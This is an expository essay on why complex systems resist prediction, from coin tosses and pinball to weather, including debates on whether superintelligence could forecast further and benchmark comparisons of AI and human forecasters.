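# Limits on prediction in complex systems, and what they imply for forecasting technological change and advanced AI

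## What a forecast needs, and the ways it can fail

Forecasting means predicting what a system will do from its present condition and some rule for how it changes. A system here can be a tossed coin, the atmosphere, a national economy, or the market for a new machine. Astronomers can predict the time of an eclipse decades ahead, but hardly anyone can predict a coin toss half a second ahead. The reasons for such limits vary by system, and they matter to anyone who has to plan around the future of technology, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Better instruments may remove a limit that comes from poor measurement, but they will not remove other limits.

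### States, rules and complex systems

A system's *state* is the set of values that describes it at one moment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), a small cannon fires a rubber ball at a wall, and the ball's position and velocity make up its state. The *initial condition* is the state when the forecast starts, here as the ball leaves the muzzle. The laws of motion are the rule that takes the ball from each state to the next.

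A system is *deterministic* if each state can have only one future. Such a system can still be unpredictable, because a forecaster never knows its exact state and a small difference in the initial condition may change the outcome. A coin toss is an everyday example. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported that a coin launched by the machine in exactly the same way landed the same way. An ordinary toss is random because the human thumb hardly ever gives the coin the same speed and spin twice. An error about the spin grows only in proportion to the time in the air, but a small error can still change the result because half a turn separates heads from tails. In some other systems, a small error in the initial condition grows exponentially.

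*Complex system* has no agreed definition. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a large number of interacting parts whose joint behavior goes far beyond the sum of their individual behaviors, and places such systems between a mechanical clock and a roll of the dice. In road traffic, for example, jams can form and dissolve without an accident or roadworks because each driver brakes in response to the car in front. In *What Is a Complex System?*, a review of a book on that question, Kinney suspects that no strict definition is possible and that the term has clear examples, such as a beehive, as well as borderline cases. This vagueness matters little for forecasting. The important property is that the parts affect one another, so a mistake about one can lead to mistakes about others.

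### Differences in the present state, and differences in the parts

*Heterogeneity* means differences between places or members within a system. It comes in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Some differences are in the system's present state. Today's wind is strong in one valley and light in the next, and by tomorrow the pattern will have changed. Other differences are built into the parts. The flaws in a rock stay where they are while the load on the rock rises and falls, and people differ in lasting ways, such as how many others must be standing before they will join a standing ovation.

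In equations, differences of state appear in the variables, which change as the system runs, while built-in differences appear in the parameters, which stay fixed. Lafuerza and Toral (2012), in *On the effect of heterogeneity in stochastic interacting-particle systems*, give each unit both a changing state (0 or 1) and its own constant. A forecaster has to measure the winds again for every forecast, but a survey of flaws or thresholds stays useful as long as the parts stay the same.

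Heterogeneity among individuals can make their total easier to predict. Suppose 100 people each decide independently whether to go out tonight. If person *i* goes with probability *p*ᵢ, the variance of the total is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). When everyone's probability is 0.5, the expected turnout is 50 and the variance is 25, so the standard deviation, or typical error, is 5 people. If instead fifty people are keen, with probability 0.9, and fifty are reluctant, with probability 0.1, the expected turnout is still 50, but the variance drops to 9 and the typical error to 3. Lafuerza and Toral prove more generally that when units are independent and their average is held fixed, built-in differences between them can only reduce the fluctuations of the total.

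If the host draws the 100 guests at random from a large population that is half keen and half reluctant, without knowing who is which, uncertainty about the mix raises the variance back to 25. The result also depends on the guests deciding independently. When Lafuerza and Toral studied a model of traders who copy one another's optimism or pessimism, giving some traders more influence than others made the collective swings larger.

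### Four sources of error

*The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) represents a forecast model as M(Y₀, X, θ), where Y₀ is the initial state, X is the set of influences from outside the system, and θ is the model's parameters. A separate term covers errors in the model's structure. A forecast can therefore fail through errors in the initial state, the parameters, the model's structure or the outside events it assumes. If the system includes people who can read the forecast, the forecast itself can also cause failure, because they may change their behavior in response.

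A forecast can fail because its starting state is imperfectly known. A driver who misjudges how far along the motorway the car is will misjudge the arrival time, even at a steady speed. *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos* (2010) attributes this error in weather forecasting to sparse stations, unobserved quantities, missing data and inaccurate readings. Better measurements reduce the error. Where they aren't available, forecasters can run the model many times from slightly different starting states and report the spread of results, a method known as an ensemble.

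A forecast can fail because its model is wrong, even if its measurements are exact. A cook who knows the exact weight of the roast and heat of the oven can still ruin dinner by using the timetable for a different cut. The cook needs a better rule, not better measurements, and finds one by checking old rules against past dinners. An ensemble offers little protection, since fifty runs of one wrong model can agree closely and all miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a habit that hides this kind of error, in which scientists assume that a model represents its target faithfully and then slide from talking about the model to talking about the world.

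**Later events from outside.** An outside event can change the odds after a forecast is made. The Oxford Martin School, a research center at Oxford University, gives an example with dice. The chance of rolling three sixes in a row is 1 in 216 with fair dice, but the odds change if a cheat has hidden a magnet that favors sixes and switches it on for some rolls and off for others. *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, by Hendry and Mizon, shows why such a shift harms forecasts more than missing information does. Missing information makes a forecaster's errors larger, but they scatter on both sides of the truth as long as the process stays the same. After an unforeseen shift in the average, the errors repeatedly fall on the same side.

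That pattern also helps to distinguish a shift from a freak result. Hendry and Mizon calculate that two successive draws ten standard deviations from the mean have a probability below one in 10,000 for any distribution with finite variance, so a run of such surprises suggests that the distribution itself has moved. Better data on the starting state would not have revealed the magnet, but a forecaster can adapt quickly after a shift. David Hendry was lecturing at the Bank of Japan in March 2009 when news arrived that Japanese exports had fallen 40 percent from a year earlier. His method forecast a 40 percent fall again for the following month, which dismayed an audience that expected a return toward normal. According to the Oxford Martin School, the year-on-year fall eventually reached 70 percent. Hendry's method had also failed to predict the collapse, but it adjusted afterward instead of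 repeating the error. Its forecasts are somewhat more erratic than those of conventional methods.

**Reactions to the forecast.** A self-affecting forecast is one that can change the reality it concerns. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls this "performative prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give one example of a forecast that makes itself more accurate and one of a forecast that makes itself less accurate. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it, which makes the road busier. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible.

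Morgenstern was too pessimistic, at least in principle. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without jumps. Suppose 80 percent of drivers would take a bridge if the published forecast were zero, and every 10 points added to the forecast lowered that share by 6 points. The outcome is then 80 − 0.6 × forecast. If the service publishes a forecast of 80 percent, only 32 percent of drivers take the bridge, but a forecast of 50 percent comes true. If instead all drivers avoid the bridge once the forecast passes some threshold, there may be no forecast that comes true once it is public.

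*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further and proves that, even with such jumps, a forecaster who can randomize the published figure can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently. Forecasts are calibrated if, roughly, events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. But the paper also constructs cases in which perfectly calibrated forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. These forecasts match the odds they helped create but don't help distinguish one occasion from another, so calibration alone is a weak test for this kind of forecast. The remedies are to model how people will respond or to keep the forecast private, neither of which depends much on more precise measurement.

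### One toss and ten thousand

Whether a system is predictable also depends on what the forecast is about, so the same system can be easy to forecast in some ways and practically impossible in others. A forecast of a *path* gives the course that events will take, such as the route of one leaf down a stream. A forecast of a *distribution* gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes, such as a 30 percent chance of rain. A forecast of an *average* gives a mean value, such as the mean journey time on a road over a month. A forecast of *timing* gives the date of an event.

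Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, retell an argument by the mathematician Joseph Keller about an idealized coin that spins end over end and lands without bouncing. Its flight lasts 2*u*/*g* seconds, where *u* is the upward speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and the number of turns it makes determines which face lands up. At 2.5 meters per second, the flight takes about half a second. A coin spinning 20 times a second then makes 10.2 turns and lands with its starting face up, while one spinning 21 times a second makes 10.7 turns and lands with the other face up. On a chart of launch speed against spin, heads and tails form alternating bands, which get thinner as the toss gets more vigorous. The bands become too thin for a person to aim for one. Because they are so thin, a person's natural variation from toss to toss covers many bands, half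 of them heads, so the share of heads settles near one half.

The share of heads in a large number of fair coin tosses can be forecast very well. For 10,000 tosses, theory gives 5,000 heads with a standard deviation of 50, or half a percentage point. The mathematician John Kerrich made 10,000 tosses in the 1940s and got 5,067 heads. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48 people, with 175,421 heads, or 50.0 percent. The study's aim was to test a prediction by Diaconis and two co-authors that real coins wobble in flight and so land on their starting side about 51 percent of the time. The coins did so in 50.8 percent of the tosses.

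Averages are not always reliable. The average of many coin tosses is steady because one toss has no influence on the next, so the deviations cancel. Physicists can describe a box of gas with three quantities, although its particles have some 10²³ ways to move. Describing a system by such averages and dropping the finer detail is called *coarse-graining*. Sornette (2008) argues in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* that nearly all successful science works at this level, so complaints about unpredictable detail miss the point. People don't need to know when they will next visit a shop, but they would like warning of the few major changes in their health, love and work. This is a persuasive account of what is worth forecasting, but Sornette's extension of the argument to all the empirical natural and social sciences is a belief.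 Where the parts of a system copy one another, their deviations may add up instead of cancelling.

It is hard to predict when a slow trend will reach an uncertain threshold, even if the trend is perfectly regular, because the error in the predicted date is the error in the estimated distance to the threshold divided by the rate of change. Suppose a bath is filling at one centimeter a minute and its owner has misjudged the remaining depth by two centimeters. The owner's estimate of when it will overflow is off by two minutes. If the bath fills at one centimeter an hour, the same misjudgment makes the estimate off by two hours.

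### Better than what?

Skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than a *baseline*, a simple forecast that requires no insight, such as the long-run average or "the same as yesterday". A forecaster who says "dry tomorrow" every day in a desert will almost always be right but shows no skill, because the long-run average gives the same forecast. One common measure of skill is 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error), which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the baseline, and negative for one that is worse.

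Coin tosses again illustrate the scale. Define the error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Forecasting 50 percent every time gives an average error of 0.25. Bartoš and colleagues found that coins land on the side they started on about 50.8 percent of the time. Forecasting 50.8 percent for that side reduces the error to 0.2499, a skill of about 0.0003. The effect is real, but it took hundreds of thousands of tosses to establish and gives almost no help in predicting any single toss. One of the 48 throwers, however, got the starting side 60 percent of the time over 2,800 tosses. For that person the skill would be about 0.04, still small but more than a hundred times larger, and it comes entirely from knowing a built-in difference between people.

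The error that remains after all this is *irreducible* only relative to some body of information. Someone who sees only the starting face can do no better than the odds, while an engineer who controls Diaconis's machine can predict every toss. Similarly, Hendry and Mizon's basic kind of unpredictability is relative to the information given, and a quantity is unpredictable in this sense if that information gives no better forecast than the quantity's overall distribution. The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast still beats its baseline, so it depends on both the information available and the baseline chosen. For anything that grows, the long-run average is easy to beat, and "the same growth as last year" is much harder. Growth rates can also change, and Hendry and Mizon note that income per person grew by a fraction of one percent a year until the Industrial Revolution and now grows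 by around 2 percent in rich countries.

Technology has a reputation for being hard to forecast. The Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems, held a workshop on the limits of prediction in 2016. Its account of the meeting described forecasting technology even five to ten years out as often little more than a guessing game. It also rated chaotic systems a fairly mild challenge compared with systems that evolve, adapt and innovate. But forecasting technology can mean forecasting the price of a product, which of two rival designs will win, or when a machine will first do a certain job. Nothing so far implies that these forecasts fail together or for the same reason. The question is which of the four failures limits each kind of forecast over the long run.

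## A pinball table, and whether greater intelligence can see further

Extending a forecast further ahead is much harder when errors multiply than when they grow steadily, as they do in a coin toss. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger (2023) works through a simple case and concludes that no intelligence could predict the game for more than about a dozen bounces.

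### Why a round disk magnifies an error

Heninger's table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimeters, and the gap between neighboring disks, *L*, is 5 centimeters. The ball keeps a constant speed and leaves each disk at the same angle it arrived, so anyone with a straightedge and compass could draw its path. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

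If two balls traveling on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit a flat wall, they leave on parallel paths, still the same distance apart. If they hit a round disk instead, they strike it at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions, so they leave on diverging paths.

The size of the effect follows from the geometry. A ball whose path is off-center by a distance *b* strikes the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. If the two paths differ by a small distance d*b*, the angles of impact differ by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ). Reflection doubles this difference, and the balls then travel at least a distance *L* to the next disk, by which point they are at least 2*L* dθ apart. Therefore:

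new error ≥ (2*L*/*R* cos θ) × old error ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × old error

With Heninger's measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each collision multiplies the error by at least 5. A collision 60 degrees off center multiplies it by at least 10. The calculation leaves out errors in the ball's velocity, which would make prediction even harder.

After *N* bounces the error has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ. Suppose it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about the width of an atom, and grows by a factor of exactly 5 at each bounce. It is only 0.04 millimeters after 8 bounces and 1 millimeter after 10. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimeters. That is more than the disk's radius, so if one ball heads for the center of the next disk, the other misses it completely.

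### What extra precision buys

If a small initial error δ₀ grows exponentially, its size after time *t* is δ₀e^(λ*t*). Here λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. A system with a positive exponent has *sensitive dependence*, meaning that small differences in the initial condition grow into large ones. Physicists call such a system *chaotic* if its motion also stays within bounds. In Heninger's game, with time counted in bounces, λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.61.

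A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If the prediction can be off by no more than 2 centimeters, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict at most 3.3 bounces. Placing it to within the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, raises the limit to 11.9. The improvement adds ln(10⁶)/ln 5 = 8.6 bounces, and each further bounce requires five times the precision. If the error grew only in proportion to time, the same improvement would make the prediction horizon a million times longer.

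Changing the table can extend the prediction horizon more than improving the measurement. Doubling the disks' width while keeping the same gaps between them would lower the minimum growth factor from 5 to 2.5 and raise the 12-bounce limit to about 21. The rule holds only if tiny errors grow at the same rate as slightly larger ones. Where tiny errors grow faster, as they may in the weather, the horizon can stay finite no matter how small the initial error is.

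Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which sets a minimum on the combined uncertainty in an object's position and momentum. An atom's width is too strict a limit for a steel pinball, which typically weighs about 80 grams. For an object that heavy, the principle allows position errors roughly ten million times smaller than an atom. Rough surfaces and thermal vibration would limit precision long before that. But Heninger's conclusion would hold even with ten million times more precision, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision and would be only ten bounces longer.

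### The case for a ceiling

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, which it defines as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, memory and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing in the future would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson reply that such foresight requires exact knowledge. In a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future only for a short time, and real knowledge is always approximate because instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, and no system is fully isolated from outside forces.

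Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why a superintelligence might barely outperform a person at a task. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that nobody can do them well, and they put long-range prediction of chaotic systems in this group. They accept that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the path isn't. In pinball, for example, a forecaster might estimate the average time a ball stays among the disks. But in some chaotic systems the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

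The argument extends more tentatively to people. Single neurons can behave chaotically, and if that makes some human behavior unpredictable, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. Heninger and Johnson say it is still unknown whether chaos in the brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect behavior.

### Avoiding, damping and steering

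The argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to skill. Heninger writes that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well", but the same essay describes professional pinball players who do perform consistently well. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the chaotic parts of the table. Heninger regards this as confirmation that chaos limits skill. Chaos does limit what a player can do among the disks, but it doesn't prevent high scores.

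An agent that can't avoid the chaos may be able to damp it. Suppose a camera tracks the ball and an electromagnet under the table corrects its path to within a tenth of a millimeter after every bounce. By the next disk the error has grown to about half a millimeter, or somewhat more after an off-center hit, and the magnet corrects it again. The ball can stay among the disks indefinitely, although nobody could have predicted its uncorrected path beyond the third bounce. Fusion engineers similarly use fast feedback to hold turbulent plasma in place. Sometimes an unstable system can be stabilized without measuring it. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down soon falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

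Sensitive dependence also lets a small, deliberate push have a large effect. Shifting the ball by 1.3 micrometers, about a fiftieth of the width of a hair, moves it 2 centimeters six bounces later. But to choose the right push, the controller has to know the ball's position to within a micrometer. Control therefore still requires prediction, but only as far as the next correction. It also requires a way to push, such as a magnet under the pinball table. Nobody has an equivalent for a hurricane, and a human opponent may act to counter the push.

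A separate objection is that the argument proves too much, because if chaos ruled out highly capable agents, it would also rule out humans. People can't predict next month's weather, but they have built houses that withstand most of it. Humans are near the limit of useful skill only if they have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting, and the pinball calculation provides no evidence about whether they have.

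Heninger and Johnson are right that greater intelligence can't remove the limit on predicting a chaotic path from a distance. But we can infer little from this limit about what an agent can achieve if it can choose its plans or intervene often, as their critics correctly point out. Neither argument settles how much better than people a machine could be at forecasting ordinary events, such as elections or oil prices, though there are now measurements of that.

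### AI systems against human forecasters

The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI systems on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a computer generates the others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The benchmark uses the Brier score, where lower is better. This is the same average squared error that came to 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50 percent on coin tosses.

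In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These scores are adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better. AI had already overtaken the general public by then. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median member of the public fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in about a year.

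AI caught up with superforecasters sooner than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028 and the median expert expected it by 2030. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions.

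Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they can see, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. Copying can't explain Cassi's result, though. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's scoring, finds that repeating the market price earns 70.93 on the market questions. On this scale, Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than copying would, and Cassi 5.67 points higher. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly lower than copying would.

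Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same new questions as the AI bots. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's scores against the Pro team. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
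|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros' lead in the last two tournaments was too small to distinguish from chance. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

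### A ceiling or a gap in skill

Until 2026, these results clearly showed that superforecasters were getting more out of the available information than the AI systems were, so some of the systems' errors were reducible. The present near-tie is harder to interpret. Scores would be close if people and machines were both near the limit of what anyone can know, but also if improving machines were merely passing the human level. The AI systems also read human analysis and market prices, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that both have reached the same limit.

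These scores can't show whether greater intelligence could see further. The Metaculus figures are relative, so they would be the same whether both teams were excellent or mediocre. An absolute score doesn't separate avoidable error from irreducible error. A forecaster who knows for certain that a coin is fair still gets a Brier score of 0.25. Cassi scored about 77 out of 100, and nobody has yet worked out how much of the 23-point shortfall is avoidable.

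There are some signs that forecasting can improve. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes misapply probability. Fixing such flaws should raise their scores. People also differ in how far ahead they can forecast. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. Seeing five times as far in Heninger's pinball game, 15 bounces instead of 3, would take about 244 million times more precision. Superforecasters had no such advantage in information, so exponentially growing errors probably weren't what limited the regular forecasters.

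All this evidence concerns fairly short forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their predictions over several years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

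The institute is now testing how well AI forecasters predict the effects of a decision in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers could also use the game to measure the best accuracy any forecaster could achieve from a given position, by reloading that position, playing it forward many times and counting how often each outcome occurs. They can't do this for a real election because it happens only once.

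## The weather: why ever better observation may buy only a few more days

In pinball, measuring the ball five times more precisely always lets us predict one more bounce, because a tiny error grows at the same rate as a slightly larger one. Weather errors may behave differently. An error about a single cloud grows much faster than an error about a storm system a thousand kilometers wide, and it can spread to the storm. If errors about still smaller eddies grow even faster, each improvement in observation extends the forecast by less than the one before, and no forecast can reach past some fixed number of days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described both kinds of error growth in the 1960s, and popular accounts of the "butterfly effect" usually confuse them.

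### One growth rate or many

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. The fluid circulates in a loop that reverses direction at irregular intervals. Lorenz found that the peak of one cycle almost determines the peak of the next, and simplified the relation to a rule for a number between 0 and 1. The rule doubles the number and, if the original number was above one half, subtracts the result from 2. A number above one half means the loop is about to reverse.

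Starting from 0.300, seven steps of this rule lead to 0.400. Starting from 0.301, they lead to 0.528, so only one forecast has the loop about to reverse. The error has doubled at every step, from 0.001 to 0.128. As in pinball, each halving of the starting error adds one more step to the forecast, without limit. Lorenz concluded that nobody could predict the distant future of the atmosphere without exact knowledge of its present state, but he couldn't say whether "distant" meant a few days or a few centuries.

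Lorenz went further in his 1969 paper. He proposed that in certain fluids with motions of many sizes, two almost identical states would, within a finite time, become as different as two states picked at random, and that making them more alike at the start would not lengthen that time. The Oxford physicist Palmer points out in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that Lorenz's three equations of 1963 can't show this because they don't describe how large and small motions affect one another.

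Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, the talk in which he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, roughly estimated how fast errors grow at large and small scales. Errors in features large enough for weather stations to detect double in about three days. If those were the only errors, each halving of them would extend good forecasts by about three days, and forecasts several weeks ahead might eventually be possible. But errors in the positions of individual clouds double in hours or less, and within a day or so they cause errors in the larger pattern. Halving these smaller-scale errors would be very difficult and would extend the forecast only by hours.

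In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz estimated that after about a day these small-scale errors leave the larger pattern wrong by about one degree. If that error doubled every three days, it would reach 2 degrees on day 4, 4 on day 7 and 8 on day 10. Growth slows as the errors approach the size of those from guessing, and Lorenz put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at a few weeks. In a 1972 talk, however, he had said that the spread of errors from small features to large ones was less firmly established than the rest of his argument. He attributed most of the forecast errors of the time to patchy observation of even the large features and to imperfect models.

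### Halving the grid

Palmer explains the 1969 result with an example. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. In the best global models, the boxes are about 10 kilometers wide. Suppose observations are perfect and the model predicts low-pressure systems well for 7 days. A bigger computer then allows boxes half as wide. The errors now come from smaller features, and if these errors grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Halving the width again adds only 1.75 days.

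| Halvings | Width of box | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 km | 7 days |
| 1 | 5 km | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 2.5 km | 12.25 days |
| 3 | 1.25 km | 13.1 days |
| 5 | 0.3 km | 13.8 days |
| No limit | 0 | 14 days |

The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), which approaches but never exceeds 14 days. Lorenz's 1975 paper suggested that a model might run ten times faster with a grid twice as coarse. By that estimate, the first five halvings would take 100,000 times as much computing and add 6.8 days. All later halvings together would add about five hours.

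Palmer chose the ratio of one half for illustration, and the ceiling depends on it. In Andrey Kolmogorov's standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide lasts about 0.63 times as long. With 0.63, the ceiling in Palmer's example is 7 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about 19 days. If the ratio were 1, every halving would add another 7 days and there would be no ceiling.

The main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model concerns this ratio. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that Lorenz emphasized results for a flow whose energy falls off with decreasing eddy size as in Kolmogorov's theory. In large weather systems, both theory and observation indicate a steeper fall. There, eddies of different sizes evolve at about the same speed, so the ratio is close to 1. The real atmosphere appears to have the steep slope at large scales and the shallower one at small scales.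 In simplified models with both slopes, Leung found in a doctoral thesis that the steep part strongly damps the fast error growth. The fast growth may appear only when global models begin to resolve features a few kilometers wide. The ceiling would still exist, but today's models may be too coarse to show it clearly.

### When the growth rate depends on the size of the error

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, replace the single Lyapunov exponent λ with a growth rate λ(δ) that depends on the size of the error, δ. Here δ is an error in wind speed. In turbulence, large eddies break into smaller ones and pass energy down to them at some rate ε. An eddy with speed *u* takes a time of about *u*²/ε to turn over. An error of size δ first disrupts the eddies whose own speed is about δ, so it grows at the rate at which those eddies turn over:

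λ(δ) ≈ ε/δ²

Halving the error therefore makes it grow four times as fast. The time an error takes to grow from its initial size δ₀ to the tolerance Δ is the sum of the times it spends at each size in between:

*T* = ∫ dδ/(λ(δ) δ), from δ₀ to Δ

If λ is constant, the integral is (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), as in pinball, and it increases without limit as δ₀ approaches zero. If λ is ε/δ², the integral becomes

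*T* ≈ (Δ² − δ₀²)/2ε

and even an initial error of zero gives a finite horizon, Δ²/2ε. The integral converges because very small errors grow so fast that they spend almost no time being small. A forecaster whose initial error is half the tolerance already has 75 percent of the longest possible horizon. Reducing the error to a tenth of the tolerance gives 99 percent, and perfect observation would add only the last 1 percent.

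Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, changes this result for extremely small errors. In a 10-meter-per-second wind with turbulence a kilometer across, it smooths out eddies smaller than a fraction of a millimeter. Errors too small to disrupt even the smallest remaining eddies all grow at one constant rate, so the logarithmic rule returns and the ceiling disappears in principle. But that rate is enormous. With these figures, the formulas of Valadão and colleagues imply that extending the forecast by 100 seconds would require shrinking the initial error by a factor of about 10 to the power 13,700.

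Thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules, would limit prediction even if we knew the initial condition perfectly. Valadão and colleagues simulated this noise in a shell model, a simplified model of turbulence that has one variable for each size of eddy and doesn't represent where the eddies are. They started two copies from exactly the same state and gave them different random noise. The copies diverged, and once the difference was large enough to affect ordinary eddies, it grew just as it did in a model without noise. The noise disturbs eddies of any given size in about the time they take to turn over once, almost regardless of how weak it is. In such a system, perfect initial data would not extend the forecast horizon. The flap of a very small butterfly's wings might not matter either, because disturbances smaller than the smallest eddies first shrank by several orders of magnitude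 in the simulations, which could leave them indistinguishable from thermal noise.

All of this rests on scaling arguments and simplified simulations. The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard laws of fluid motion, don't include thermal noise, and Palmer notes that nobody knows whether they rigorously imply a finite horizon. The question is related to the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problem on whether the equations always have smooth, unique solutions. A proof either way would matter little to forecasters, who can't reduce their errors by a factor of 10 to the power 13,700. They need to know how strongly errors about clouds affect forecasts of large weather systems, and recent experiments have reopened that question.

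### A month of skill, with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates were only slightly longer. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the initial error in current forecasts by 90% would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other simulations gave 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

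Vonich and Hakim challenge these figures using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. It takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the next one, and then repeats this using its own output. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast from the recorded weather at a given moment and compared it with the weather that followed. They calculated how small changes to the starting state would have altered the error, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this up to 100 times, first for two days of weather and then for longer periods, up to 14 days.

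They did this for 732 starting times, midnight and noon Greenwich time on every day of 2020. At ten days, the average squared error fell by 86 percent, and by at least 77 percent in every case. The typical error, before squaring, was therefore a little over a third of its previous size. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and 32 days of later weather. These forecasts of pressure patterns about five kilometers up had detectable skill for 33 days and met a common standard for useful skill for 27.5 days. The adjustments were small, typically a third of a degree for temperatures in the lower atmosphere, which is about the size of the usual errors in forecasters' estimates of the present weather.

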